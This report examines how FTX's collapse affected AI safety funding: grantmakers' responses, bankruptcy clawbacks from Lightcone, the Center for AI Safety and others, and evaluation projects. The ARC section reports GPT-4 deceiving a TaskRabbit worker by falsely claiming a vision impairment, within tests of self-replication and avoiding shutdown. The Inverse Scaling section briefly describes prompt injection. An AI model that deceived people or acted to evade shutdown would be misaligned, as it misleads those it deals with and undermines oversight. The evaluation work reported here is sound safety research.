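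The Long-Term Future Fund paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants from January 2022 to April 2023, an average of about $37,000 each (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). It raised its bar for funding at the end of 2022 because less money was available for work on the long-term future. If its numerical ratings were consistent over time, the new bar would have excluded 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year. We can't compare this directly with Open Philanthropy's figures, which are shares of dollars rather than of grants.

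From March to May 2023 the fund spent about $1 million a month despite its higher bar, compared with an average of roughly $760,000 a month over the 16 months of the report. Applications rose from 35 a month in late 2021 to 69 in 2022 and 90 in early 2023. As at Open Philanthropy, the field's growth and the loss of FTX money had left more good applicants competing for each dollar.

By 3 July 2023 the fund had $992,870.53 in reserve, about one month's spending, and wanted to raise at least $10 million for the coming year. It put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that its managers had judged worth funding even by the stricter standard. Bergal thought the fund would make several of them after the fundraising drive.

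Open Philanthropy offered to add $2 for every $1 that small donors gave over the next six months, up to $3.5 million. The fund had to raise $1.75 million to get the full match, which would bring the total to $5.25 million, about half of its target. The offer replaced direct grants from Open Philanthropy as part of a plan to make the two funders more independent of each other, so the shortage in mid-2023 was partly a result of that separation. The shortage came eight months after FTX failed, too late to affect people's requests for emergency money in November, but in time to affect the same people's next grant applications. In September, Linchuan Zhang, one of the fund's managers, put the remaining gap at $450,000 a month for the following six months.

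One donor asked why the fund did not split its grants into three-month instalments so that it could support more people at once. The fund's managers answered that even a year of funding was precarious for an independent researcher. They expected that with three months of funding, many grantees would spend much of their time looking for other jobs, and some would leave for universities or companies.

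The managers also reassessed past grants. In early 2022, Zhang had recommended $200,000 for three software engineers to build Manifold Markets, a forecasting site. By June 2023 he was still broadly glad of the grant, but thought the same $200,000 was "arguably much more costly now than a year ago". Oliver Habryka, another manager, had been setting stipends about 30% below industry pay. He wondered whether the fund should pay researchers substantially less, even if it lost some of them, to cope better with funding shocks.

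### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

The Survival and Flourishing Fund normally makes grants in two rounds a year, which is too slow for an organisation that has just lost its income. It already had volunteers, called Speculation Grantors, who each had a budget for approving grants between rounds. After the collapse, Tallinn doubled these budgets, and the fund told the many organisations asking for fast money that about 20 grantors now had some $10 million between them, up from $4 million initially.

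Little of this was extra money, because the fund deducted an organisation's Speculation Grant from any larger grant it later won in the main round. A Speculation Grant added to the total only where it was bigger than the amount the main round recommended.

We can see how this worked by comparing two lists of grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* (2022) covers the second half of 2022, and its *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) covers the following six months. Adding up the entries gives:

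| | Second half of 2022 | First half of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | 28 | 30 |
| Total | about $9.6 million | about $20.7 million |
| Median grant | $200,000 | $420,000 |
| Speculation Grants | 6, worth $0.67 million | 11, worth $2.17 million |

The value of the Speculation Grants more than tripled, but only one of the 11 in early 2023 was larger than the main round's recommendation. That grant, to the Centre for the Governance of AI, was larger by $199,000. The other ten gave recipients money earlier without increasing the total. Early payment could still have helped an organisation with only a few months' reserves, since the fund planned to distribute the main round's money by the end of May. The list does not show which recipients had lost FTX money.

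The growth of the main round mattered more. The fund had expected to distribute about $10 million, according to its *SFF-2023-H1 Grant Round Application Announcement*, but distributed about twice that. The number of grants hardly changed while the median grant doubled, so the extra money mostly made grants larger. The total grew partly because the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, joined Tallinn as a funder in this round.

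About $13 million of the round went to AI safety, compared with an estimated $7 million in all of 2022. The $6 million increase would replace nearly a fifth of the Future Fund's $32 million, though not necessarily for the same projects. The copy of the fund's home page on Longterm Wiki lists totals across all areas of $16 million for 2022, $33 million for 2023 and $41 million for 2024.

### Nonlinear and the new grantmakers

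Nonlinear's emergency fund was much smaller. It drew on the organisation's operating budget and on individual donors, and paid less than $10,000 per grant. An intern who worked on it wrote that Nonlinear had so far received about 40 applications and approved around ten of the most urgent, so the approved grants totalled less than about $100,000 at that point. About eight applicants had said they needed an answer within a week, one of them in under three days, so even Open Philanthropy's six-week target could have been too slow for them.

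Skoglund and Jona counted five new grantmakers in 2023. Four of them planned to give a combined $8.5 million to $9.7 million that year, although it was unclear how much of this was additional. The five included Manifund, which revived regranting, and Lightspeed Grants, which Lightcone ran and Tallinn largely funded. Lightspeed received around 600 applications and eventually recommended $9.62 million in grants, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund included in its announcement for the second half of 2023. The number of applications suggests that many small projects were still looking for money, though it doesn't show how many merited funding.

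### Large and small projects

The emergency money we can identify comes to about $3 million, counting the individual career grants, the Speculation Grants of early 2023 and the most that Nonlinear's first ten grants could have cost. Some of it went to projects that FTX had never funded. The total is not an estimate of how much was replaced, because it leaves out Open Philanthropy's grants to affected organisations, which were probably the largest part of the response.

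A July 2023 forecast predicted that the main funders would spend about 30% less on AI safety in 2023 than in 2022. If every other funder had given the same amount as in 2022, the loss of the Future Fund would have reduced the total by 27%, so the forecast implies almost no net replacement. Skoglund and Jona agreed that spending would probably fall, but by less, because they thought the forecast underestimated Open Philanthropy's spending.

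Established organisations seem to have had better chances of getting funding than individuals. An organisation that needed several hundred thousand dollars could apply to both Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which roughly doubled its giving. An individual who needed $40,000 could not normally apply to the Survival and Flourishing Fund. That left Open Philanthropy, which was short of staff, the Long-Term Future Fund, which was running out of money, and Nonlinear, whose grants were too small to pay for a year's work.

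Small grants take little money to replace but a lot of attention, because someone has to judge each one. The Future Fund had more than 100 regrantors to help judge them. When it closed, AI safety lost most of that capacity along with the money, and a larger budget at Open Philanthropy would not have restored the capacity.

However, Open Philanthropy was clearly able to fund individuals and small projects. It favoured small grants during its pause, and its open calls in 2022 had found what Berger described as hundreds of promising grants of this kind. To find out whether it funded the Future Fund's smaller grantees, we would need to know how many applied under the November call and how many it refused, broken down by the size of the grant they had lost.

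Without those figures, the best method is to look for the Future Fund's grantees in other funders' lists. This works better for organisations than for individuals, some of whom don't appear under their own names. In the Long-Term Future Fund's report, for example, 52 grantees who received a total of $1.41 million had asked not to have public entries. Even a match may not show that the new grant replaced FTX money. Ought, which had received the largest AI regrant, got $358,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in early 2023, but the grant was for "General Support", and Ought might have received the same amount if FTX had survived.

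## What the bankruptcy estate recovered from AI safety organisations

The FTX estate recovered tens of millions of dollars from charities, but probably only about $3 million to $12 million of that was AI safety money. Most grantees who feared a clawback seem to have repaid nothing, but they faced up to two years of uncertainty, and some had to pay for lawyers.

### How clawbacks work

A company that is about to fail can harm its creditors by paying a favoured few or by giving its assets away. US bankruptcy law lets the estate undo both kinds of transfer, under separate rules.

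The preference rule lets a bankruptcy estate take back some payments that the company made to existing creditors in the 90 days before it filed. FTX filed on 11 November 2022, so its 90 days began on 13 August. If a company owes money to ten suppliers and pays one of them in full the week before it files, the estate can take that payment back and share it among all ten. The rule has exceptions, including one for payments in the ordinary course of business. An instalment of a grant that FTX had already promised might count as paying a debt, but it is harder to see how a new gift could.

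The fraudulent-transfer rule was the bigger threat to grantees. The federal version, reproduced in vLex's *11 U.S.C. § 548*, reaches back two years, and some state laws reach back further. The estate can win in either of two ways:

- It can show that the company made the payment with "actual intent to hinder, delay, or defraud" its creditors.
- It can show that the company got less than "reasonably equivalent value" in return and was insolvent at the time, or became insolvent because of the payment.

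In both cases the recipient may be entirely innocent.

Recipients have a defence under subsection (c) of the same law (govinfo's *Title 11—Bankruptcy § 548*). Someone who took the money in good faith and gave something in return can keep up to the value of what they gave. Reinhart's *Mind Your Netting* describes a case in which the recipient had provided property with a market rent of $253,333 but was paid more. A federal appeals court let it keep that amount and ordered it to return the other $114,348.

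The same calculation puts charities at a disadvantage. A shop that sold FTX $100,000 worth of computers at a fair price could keep all $100,000. A charity that received $100,000 for research might have acted in equally good faith and done excellent work, but the public benefited, not FTX. The charity could argue that FTX got good publicity, but it would have to put a dollar value on the publicity.

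Congress gave charities some protection in 1998, but only for donations from individuals who did not mean to defraud creditors. People who received FTX money through another charity had a somewhat better defence, because the law protects later recipients who gave value in good faith and did not know that anyone could challenge the original payment.

### Grants before and after August 2022

Contrary to common belief, grantees did not automatically have to repay what they received in the 90-day period that began in mid-August 2022, and earlier grants were not safe from recovery. To recover a payment made within the 90 days, the estate had to make a claim, which the grantee could contest. The two-year period for fraudulent transfers began in November 2020, more than a year before the Future Fund opened, so it covered every grant the fund made.

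In practice, a grant's size mattered more than its date in determining whether the estate pursued it. Robert Cleary, the independent examiner the court appointed to review the investigations into FTX, published his findings in May 2024 (Cleary (2024), in *Report of Robert J. Cleary, Examiner*). *FTX Examiner Report*, a post from Open Philanthropy's legal team, quotes the passage on charities. The estate's lawyers worked through a list of more than 1,200 donations, starting with the largest, and concluded that the smallest would cost more to recover than they were worth. By then the estate had collected about $70 million from more than 50 non-profits without suing any of them, an average of at most $1.4 million each.

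The estate had until November 2024 to sue. According to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, recipients should be safe if the estate had not filed a complaint against them by then and they had not signed an agreement extending the deadline. Neither receiving a demand letter nor negotiating in response to it extended the deadline. White, who writes a newsletter about cryptocurrency, counted over thirty new suits by the estate within a few days that month, several against political committees and non-profits.

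### Effective Ventures

Effective Ventures was a pair of charities, one British and one American, that housed several effective altruism projects. These projects included the Centre for Effective Altruism, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity.

In November 2023 the estate asked the court to approve a $22.5 million settlement with Effective Ventures' American charity. Soon afterwards, Effective Ventures' *EV updates* gave a total of $26,786,503, which includes the British charity's repayment. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, put that repayment at $4,246,503, leaving $22,540,000 for the American charity.

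The total equalled everything the two charities had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. In return, the estate gave up its claim to about $2.7 million that the American charity had received in 2018 and 2019. A commenter on Habryka's forum page thought the charity had better defences for the 2018 money, which it had received more than four years before the bankruptcy, when Alameda may still have been solvent.

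Little of the money was specifically for AI safety. Most of the American charity's share had been meant for the Centre for Effective Altruism and Longview, which advises large donors. Another $2.5 million was for the Atlas Fellowship, and about $750,000 each was for the Long-Term Future Fund and Giving What We Can. The Future Fund had granted the Long-Term Future Fund $3.9 million in all, so the rest of that money may have gone through the British charity or never arrived.

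Effective Ventures promised that none of its projects would have to contribute to the settlement. The money had come either from FTX or from donors who had agreed to this use. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, guessed that Open Philanthropy was covering the American share. If so, the settlement may have used money that would otherwise have gone to other grants, though we can't tell which.

Effective Ventures announced that it would turn all its projects into independent organisations over the next one to two years, partly because the events of 2022 had shown the disadvantages of keeping so many together.

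### The Center for Applied Rationality and Lightcone

On 13 May 2024, the estate sued the Center for Applied Rationality, a non-profit that teaches reasoning skills. PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024) also lists the FTX Foundation and two Lightcone companies as defendants. Lightcone was legally a project of the center, and most of the dispute concerned Lightcone's money.

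The estate sought about $5 million from Lightcone. Habryka said that about $4 million of this was grants and $1 million was a deposit FTX had paid towards Lightcone's purchase of a hotel in Berkeley. The sale closed on 4 November 2022, a week before the bankruptcy, and by the time the deposit was due back to FTX, none of Lightcone's contacts there were available to collect it. Habryka said that Lightcone had never owned the deposit and that a title company still held it when the estate sued.

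FTX had made the payments on six dates between March and October 2022. The estate also demanded the payments made on the three dates before 13 August.

By November 2022 Lightcone had spent almost all of the $4 million on LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum (a related site for technical work) and an office for researchers. It ran out of money in early 2023. Habryka asked Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund for money to return to FTX's creditors. Open Philanthropy refused, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave barely enough to cover Lightcone's existing bills. Lightcone then offered the estate about $700,000, most of what it had, but the estate rejected the offer without a counter-offer.

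The two sides settled later in 2024 for $1.7 million. Lightcone Infrastructure's *The Lightcone is nothing without its people* puts the settlement at around half of what Lightcone had received from FTX and its legal costs at another 15%, or roughly $600,000 if the grants came to $4 million. Tallinn and an organisation linked to the Survival and Flourishing Fund provided the $1.7 million, mostly as an advance on future donations. Tallinn would pay only half of any grants that the fund's advisers recommended for Lightcone until the withheld half added up to $1.29 million, so Lightcone would need about $2.6 million in recommendations before it received full grants again.

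Lightcone made deep cuts, but the lawsuit was only one cause. It shrank from about $8 million a year to $3 million during 2023, before the estate sued. In 2024 it cut salaries by half on average for more than six months, and Habryka gave up his pay. Open Philanthropy's main funders had also stopped accepting recommendations to support Lightcone, apparently out of concern for their reputation. Lightcone very roughly estimated that losing FTX and Open Philanthropy had removed two thirds of its 2022 funding, and that repaying Tallinn would take another sixth.

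The case also took up most of Habryka's energy for a year. He had hoped to start a successor to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which had closed, but FTX's lawsuit made Lightcone a poor place to host it.

### The Center for AI Safety

The $6.5 million gift that Nover described as a target of the estate went to the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit in San Francisco. On 25 October 2023 the estate asked the court for permission to subpoena the center's records of payments from FTX and any contracts between them (Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023)), but it was not yet asking for repayment.

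FTX paid the Center for AI Safety at least $6.5 million between May and September 2022, according to crypto.news' *FTX probes $6.5m payments to Center for AI Safety*. The estate said it had spoken to the center by phone in August 2023 and exchanged emails in early October, but that the center had not voluntarily accounted for the money. PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit* called the money a gift from Bankman-Fried, while the estate treated it as a transfer by FTX. The distinction matters legally because the 1998 protection for charities covers only gifts from individuals.

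It is unclear whether the center repaid anything, or cut any staff or programmes because of the claim. It had some protection, because Open Philanthropy gave it $5.16 million in November 2022, the month of the bankruptcy. If the center had to return all $6.5 million of the FTX money, the new grant would have covered about 80% of the repayment but left little for new work.

### Anthropic

FTX had paid about $500 million for its shares in Anthropic. When FTX failed, Anthropic kept the cash and the estate kept the shares.

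In 2024 the estate sold about two thirds of its stake in Anthropic for $884 million, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in Marginal Revolution's *FTX Customers Poised to Recover All Funds Lost in Collapse* (2024). At the same price, the whole stake would have been worth about $1.3 billion. The buyers paid the estate, so the sale did not change Anthropic's research budget. Anthropic lost a shareholder that might have invested again, but it did not have to repay anything.

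A clawback would also have been much harder to win against Anthropic than against a charity, because Anthropic had given FTX valuable shares in return for its money. Those shares turned out to be worth far more than FTX had paid.

*How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI* warned in December 2022 that much of FTX's $530 million for AI organisations might have to be returned, but about 94% of that sum was its investment in Anthropic. The estate made more than twelve times as much from selling the Anthropic stake as it had collected from all the non-profits by May 2024.

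### How much AI safety money went back

We can add up the amounts in the three cases that involved AI safety grants:

| Organisation | Amount the estate claimed or asked about | Amount known to have been repaid |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Applied Rationality and Lightcone | about $5 million | $1.7 million |
| Center for AI Safety | $6.5 million | unknown |
| Long-Term Future Fund, through Effective Ventures' American charity | about $0.75 million | about $0.75 million |
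| Total | about $12.3 million | about $2.5 million |

So up to $9.8 million in these cases was only ever under threat, including the $1 million deposit that Lightcone said it never had.

The $2.5 million is a minimum because it leaves out two repayments. BERI, a charity that supports university research on existential risk, returned all its FTX funds after settlement proceedings, and the Alignment Research Center returned its grant. These repayments probably bring the total to at least $3 million.

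A higher estimate starts from the $70 million that non-profits had returned to the estate by May 2024. About 15% of the Future Fund's money had gone to AI by June 2022. If AI made up the same share of the returned money, its part would be $10.5 million, and Lightcone's later settlement raises that to about $12 million. This is probably too high, because Effective Ventures paid more than a third of the $70 million, and most of that was for other purposes. It could be too low if the Center for AI Safety and several other large AI grantees repaid in full.

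By these estimates, AI safety groups returned the equivalent of roughly 10% to 40% of the $32 million that the Future Fund had awarded for AI safety by August 2022. Other funders sometimes bore the cost instead of the group that received the grant. Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's affiliate paid the estate $1.7 million on Lightcone's behalf, money that could have funded other AI safety work.

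### The cost to grantees who repaid nothing

More than 50 non-profits had repaid money by May 2024, while the list of donations had over 1,200 entries. Some non-profits had received several donations, but the gap is so large that most recipients had probably not repaid anything.

Recipients of small grants could not be sure the estate would leave them alone, though. Open Phil knew of many grantees with less than $50,000 who had received demand letters, and did not know what cutoff the estate would use. A grantee who did not respond to a lawsuit would probably lose by default, so even those with a good defence had reason to find a lawyer.

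The estate's legal costs gave small grantees some reason to hope it would not pursue them. One commenter put its lawyers' hourly rates at $750 to $1,000 for junior staff and about $2,000 for senior staff. At $1,000 an hour, 50 hours of work would cost as much as the estate could recover from a $50,000 grant.

No public total exists for what grantees spent on lawyers. GiveWell's case, which was uncontested and outside AI safety, gives some idea of the costs. GiveWell had received $1.5 million of FTX money through another charity and passed it on to its recommended charities in May 2022. The estate proposed that GiveWell and the intermediary each repay half, minus legal and administrative costs. GiveWell paid $625,000 in May 2024, which implies costs of about $125,000, or 8% of the grant. GiveWell could deduct these costs from its repayment, whereas Lightcone had to pay its legal fees on top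 of its settlement. A researcher with a $40,000 stipend would have struggled to pay even a small part of either bill in advance.

For some recipients outside the United States, the uncertainty lasted beyond November 2024. A grantee in New Zealand noted that the time limit there is six years, which would run until 2028, but doubted that the estate would hire local lawyers to pursue a small grant.

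### Whether grantees ought to repay

Grantees and other members of the effective altruism community disagreed about whether recipients should return FTX money even if no court ordered them to. Those in favour of returning it argued that the money had belonged to FTX's customers, who never agreed to give it away. On this view, a grantee's agreement with Bankman-Fried had no moral force, and carrying on with the planned project was like continuing to drive a car after learning it was stolen.

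In the first days after the collapse, a widely read set of answers on the Effective Altruism Forum advised grantees to neither spend the money nor return it yet. Someone who repaid outside the proper legal process might have to pay again when the estate made its claim. This risk justified waiting, including for the academics who tried to repay, but it did not justify keeping the money permanently.

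The harder disagreement was about money that grantees had already spent. In *Funding from FTX*, the Alignment Research Center called its own decision about returning the money straightforward, since it had most of its grant left and other supporters were willing to fill the gap. It thought the question was more complex for organisations that had worse fundraising prospects and had spent the money on projects they would not otherwise have done. Grantees whose projects had depended most on FTX would therefore find it hardest to pay the money back.

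A commenter asked Habryka of Lightcone why he had not offered to return the FTX money, given how much he had written about the harm FTX did. He replied that almost nothing was left by the time the fraud came to light, and that he would probably have repaid the money if Lightcone had been able to. He had also followed several lawyers' advice not to answer the estate's first messages, which he later thought was a mistake.

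A charity that has already spent its grant may have to ask other donors for the money to repay it, and they may reasonably prefer funding new research to compensating FTX's customers. But another commenter pointed out that a charity in Lightcone's position had at least got some use out of the money, while the customers had got nothing. This seems a good reason for the charity to bear some of the loss, though not necessarily all.

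Habryka and the commenter disagreed about the law. Habryka thought it treated charities unfairly, and said several judges had called for changes after reluctantly ruling against non-profits. He wanted Congress to extend the 1998 protection to gifts from companies and foundations. The commenter replied that this would not have helped in a case like FTX, because the protection does not apply when the donor intended to defraud creditors. If the law allowed only a very short time to recover donations, the owners of a failing company could give its money to their favourite causes and leave the creditors with less.

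In early 2024 the estate's lawyers told the court that they expected to repay customers in full, which seemed to weaken the case for returning grants. The Alignment Research Center had said it might reconsider returning its grant if customers and creditors were made whole, but it returned the money anyway. As Marginal Revolution noted, full repayment did not include most of the increase in the value of bitcoin after the collapse, so customers who had kept bitcoin at FTX could be repaid in full and still be much worse off than if they had held the coins themselves.

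Grantees who repaid could in principle become creditors and get some of the money back. But a forum post about organisations that return FTX funds lists several exceptions, including for grantees who waived this right in a settlement or gave FTX nothing of value in exchange for the grant. These exceptions could rule out many charities.

One grantee waited until the deadline for lawsuits had passed, then donated their whole grant to GiveWell's Top Charities Fund and to GiveDirectly, which gives cash to people in poverty. The grantee did not profit from the fraud, but the donation returned nothing to FTX's customers.

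## What happened to evaluation and interpretability projects

The collapse does not seem to have stopped any evaluation projects we can follow. The Alignment Research Center found other money, and three contests with Future Fund prizes were almost over by November 2022. Interpretability had received so few FTX-linked grants that we can learn little from the collapse about whether the field depended on them.

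| Project | FTX money | Stage in November 2022 | Other known funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Research Center | $1.25 million | Under way, most of the grant unspent | $1.25 million from Open Philanthropy |
| Gabriel Recchia's study of flawed arguments | $380,000 | Probably early | None identified |
| Inverse Scaling Prize | $250,000 | Entries closed, final winners not yet announced | $49,500 from Open Philanthropy |
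| MineRL BASALT competition | $155,000 | Close to its end | Three companies and Open Philanthropy |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | $50,000 | Close to its end | None identified |
| Evan Murphy's interpretability research | $30,000 | Unclear | None identified |

These grants total about $2.1 million, equivalent to roughly 7% of the $32 million the Future Fund had awarded for AI safety by August 2022. They probably give too favourable a picture, because a project that published a paper is easier to trace than one that ended quietly.

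The Future Fund also gave $250,000 to Apollo Academic Surveys, which collects the opinions of academic experts. Apollo Academic Surveys is unrelated to Apollo Research, an AI evaluation organisation founded in 2023.

### The Alignment Research Center

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) began as a small nonprofit for theoretical work on alignment. In 2022 it set up a team under Beth Barnes to test whether language models could act dangerously with little human help, for example by getting money, copying themselves to other computers and avoiding shutdown.

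ARC received $1.25 million from the FTX Foundation in 2022, before the collapse. Afterward, ARC planned to return the full amount, which meant using other donations to replace whatever it had already spent. By 2024 it had returned the money to FTX's bankruptcy estate, minus legal and administrative expenses.

Since ARC had not spent most of the grant, FTX had paid for less than $625,000 of its work by November. The rest could have affected that work only as a reserve, though a small organisation can hire more confidently if it knows it can pay salaries for another year. ARC was also still doing theoretical research, so we can't tell how much of the grant would have gone to evaluations.

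In November 2022, the month of FTX's bankruptcy, Open Philanthropy recommended $1.25 million to ARC for general support over two years. Its previous grant to ARC, in March, had been for $265,000. The new grant was exactly the same size as the FTX grant, and ARC said at the time that other supporters were happy to fill the gap. This suggests that Open Philanthropy was replacing the FTX money.

But this isn't proof, because Open Philanthropy's description of the grant mentions the March grant but not FTX, and a funder that already supported ARC might have been planning a larger grant anyway. Open Philanthropy had paused most new commitments of this kind that month, so it must have either approved the grant before the pause or made an exception for ARC.

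How much ARC lost depends on why Open Philanthropy made its grant. If the grant was meant to replace FTX's, ARC ended up with about as much money as before. If Open Philanthropy would have made the grant anyway, the collapse cost ARC half of the $2.5 million it would otherwise have had from the two funders. In both cases, ARC had enough money to continue.

The evaluations team showed no obvious sign of slowing. OpenAI gave it early access to GPT-4, and the team tested whether the model could gather resources and copy itself. In one trial, the model persuaded a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs) by claiming to have a vision impairment. A researcher operated the website for the model. The team concluded from these preliminary tests that the versions of GPT-4 it had tried could not yet replicate on their own. OpenAI published the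 results in March 2023, four months after the bankruptcy. The team also tested Anthropic's model Claude, and in December 2023 it became a separate nonprofit called METR.

By November 2022, then, other funders could have replaced the FTX grant to ARC. The grant may have helped ARC start its evaluations team sooner by giving it a larger reserve, but it was probably not the reason ARC started the team, because ARC had other supporters from early in the year. ARC was also unusually easy to rescue because Open Philanthropy already knew its work.

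### The Inverse Scaling Prize: what the money bought

Language models usually get better at a task as developers make them larger and train them on more text. The Inverse Scaling Prize was a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. Researchers at New York University and FAR AI, a nonprofit that supports AI safety research, ran it.

The organisers thought such tasks could expose a flaw in how developers train models. A language model learns to predict the next word in a text. If it gets better at prediction but worse at something people want from it, training may be teaching it the wrong behaviour. *Announcing the Inverse Scaling Prize ($250k Prize Pool)* presented the contest as a concrete problem for newcomers to alignment, though the organisers were fairly unsure how useful it would be.

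*Inverse Scaling Prize ($100k grand prize) submissions are open!* (Kim, 2022) advertised the contest to linguists and credited the Future Fund with the prize money. Entrants had to build a dataset of at least 300 examples and test it on publicly available models. The organisers then tested the entries on private models to catch tasks that exploited the quirks of one company's models.

They paid out far less than they had offered:

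| Prize | Offered | Awarded |
|---|---|---|
| Grand prize, $100,000 | 1 | 0 |
| Second prize, $20,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Third prize, $5,000 | 10 | 11 |
| Total value | $250,000 | $55,000 |

The contest opened on 27 June 2022, and the last deadline was 27 October, two weeks before the Future Fund's staff resigned. The $250,000 still seemed secure while all the entrants were working, so the collapse didn't put anyone off entering. It could still affect whether the winners got their money and whether the organisers finished the analysis.

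On 12 December the organisers announced that the Future Fund was no longer providing the prize pool. That month, Open Philanthropy granted FAR AI $49,500 for the contest. The organisers named the final winners in January 2023 and promised to pay the eligible ones. In March they announced that Open Philanthropy had funded the pool.

The replacement grant was $5,500 less than the face value of the 11 prizes. Some winners may have been ineligible for cash because the rules excluded staff of FAR AI, Anthropic, New York University and the Future Fund.

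The contest's replacement grant was about 80% smaller than the original $250,000. But most of the original grant was for prizes that nobody won, so the smaller one was probably enough to pay everyone who was owed money. Subtracting replacement grants from lost ones would give a shortfall of $200,500 here, even though the contest needed almost none of that money.

The judges do not seem to have become stricter after the money was gone. In the first round, the rules allowed up to two second prizes, but the organisers awarded none and chose only four third prizes from 43 submissions, according to *Inverse Scaling Prize*, the announcement of the first-round winners. They published that decision in September, when FTX still looked healthy. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) explained in *Inverse Scaling* that no entry in either round met the criteria for a larger prize. Many of the tasks showed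 inverse scaling, but they did not show convincingly enough that failure would have serious real-world consequences.

### What the contest found

McKenzie and colleagues counted 99 submissions over the two rounds. They tested the entries on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind trained with between 10^18 and 10^23 arithmetic operations, a range of about 100,000-fold. They also paid contractors to check a sample of answers from each winning task, since a dataset with many wrong answers would make better models look worse. The contractors agreed with at least 98% of the answers on every winning task.

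The paper gives four likely causes of inverse scaling:

- The model follows something it has memorised instead of its instructions. One task asked for a version of "Absence makes the heart grow fonder" that ended in "heavy", and larger models were more likely to write "fonder".
- The model imitates mistakes that are common in its training text, such as errors in logic.
- The model does an easier task than the one in the question. Asked what a beagle is *not*, a larger model may overlook the "not" and choose "dog".
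- The examples in the prompt are correct but misleading.

A task about gambling shows how the last of these works. The prompt described a series of bets and whether each had been a good decision. In all the examples, the good bets won and the bad bets lost. The final question then described someone who had a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5, and who happened to win. The expected value of that bet is

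0.06 × $5 − 0.94 × $50 = −$46.70

so it was a bad decision despite the win. Small models guessed more or less at random. Many larger models noticed the pattern in the examples, concluded that winning bets are good bets, and consistently gave the wrong answer.

Performance often recovered in even larger models. Accuracy on the gambling task fell across successive OpenAI models and then jumped to 100% with GPT-4. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) tested larger Google models and found that performance eventually improved on six of the 11 winning tasks. Adding one worked example to the prompt removed the downward trend on all of them. McKenzie and colleagues were more cautious, noting that the largest Google models still did worse than the small ones on three of the supposedly recovered tasks, and that GPT-4 still did poorly on the altered quotations.

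One task, which tested prompt injection, showed the opposite trend. In prompt injection, text that a model is supposed to process contains instructions that the model wrongly follows. Performance improved with model size at first and then got worse, so results from small models would have been falsely reassuring.

The contest continued to influence research after the prizes were settled. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) applies the same idea to models that reason before they answer, and presents tasks on which more reasoning leads to worse answers.

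### Whether FTX drove the contest

The Future Fund's regrant was for prizes, and much of the contest relied on other resources. Anthropic and DeepMind tested entries on their private models, and OpenAI let participants use its models for free. Another 17 people helped review entries as volunteers. McKenzie and colleagues also had support from Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Futures and the US National Science Foundation.

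These resources might have been enough for a smaller contest. Only $55,000 in prizes was awarded, but the offer of $250,000 probably attracted people who would have ignored a $55,000 contest. Kim put the $100,000 grand prize in the title of her announcement, and nobody could have known that it would go unclaimed.

Open Philanthropy's grant doesn't show whether it would have funded the contest originally. By December, the entries were in, the likely cost was modest, and refusing would have left researchers without prizes they had been promised. Promising $250,000 in June for tasks that nobody had yet found was a much riskier decision. Another funder could therefore replace FTX in paying the prizes, but FTX's support probably made the contest itself happen sooner. The contest could also have depended on FTX, if the organisers would not have gone ahead with a smaller pool.

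The collapse doesn't seem to have weakened FAR AI either. The regrant was meant to fund prizes for outside researchers, so losing it did not directly threaten FAR AI's salaries. Open Philanthropy's *FAR AI — General Support (2022)* records a separate grant of $625,000 in December, two and a half times the regrant. Open Philanthropy later gave FAR AI $645,750, and then $2.4 million in 2024, for projects mentored by Ethan Perez, one of the contest's organisers.

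### The MineRL BASALT competition

BASALT is the only one of these contests with a clear record from before the Future Fund existed. Teams build AI agents to do tasks in the video game Minecraft that are easy to describe but hard to score automatically, such as making a beautiful waterfall and taking a scenic picture of it. Without a built-in score, the agents have to learn from human demonstrations and feedback.

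The contest first ran in 2021, with $11,000 in prizes according to AIcrowd, which hosted it. For 2022, AIcrowd's *Welcome to NeurIPS 2022* advertised $20,000 in ordinary prizes and a $100,000 "Blue Sky" award for especially surprising results. The Future Fund's regrant was for $155,000, and BERI, a charity that supports university research, administered it.

Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, compared the two years:

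| | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 37 | 63 |
| Individual participants | 358 | 446 |
| Submissions | 271 | 504 |
| Teams that beat the organisers' baselines | 10 | 11 |

The number of submissions nearly doubled, but only one more team did better than the organisers' sample solutions. Milani and colleagues thought most of the growth came from less experienced teams, and attributed it partly to a new introductory track. The larger prizes may also have helped, but they do not seem to have attracted many more strong teams.

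The organisers awarded all $20,000 of the ordinary prizes: $14,000 to the top three teams, $5,000 in research prizes and $1,000 to people who had helped other participants. Milani and colleagues do not mention a Blue Sky winner. The collapse could explain this, or the judges may have seen nothing surprising enough, since the best AI agent scored 0.73 and the two human experts scored 2.17 and 2.43 (higher is better).

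Some of the contest's most useful results came from judging the entries. The organisers showed people videos of two agents attempting the same task and asked which had done better. In 2021, judges called 80% of comparisons a draw, which made it hard to rank the agents. In 2022, the organisers recruited more judges, required them to explain their choices and threw out 417 poor answers. Draws fell to between 28% and 44%, depending on the task, although Milani and colleagues warned that a change in how judges were recruited might explain the difference.

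*BEDD* (2023) released the 3,049 remaining judgements, along with almost 14,000 videos of people completing the tasks. It shows why one pass-or-fail score can mislead. The winning team's agent made waterfalls about as reliably as the human players, but it was worse at choosing a good location and taking a good picture. Detailed judgements like these take many hours of work. A sample of 394 comparisons took nearly 34 hours, so all 3,049 would have taken about 260 hours at the same rate.

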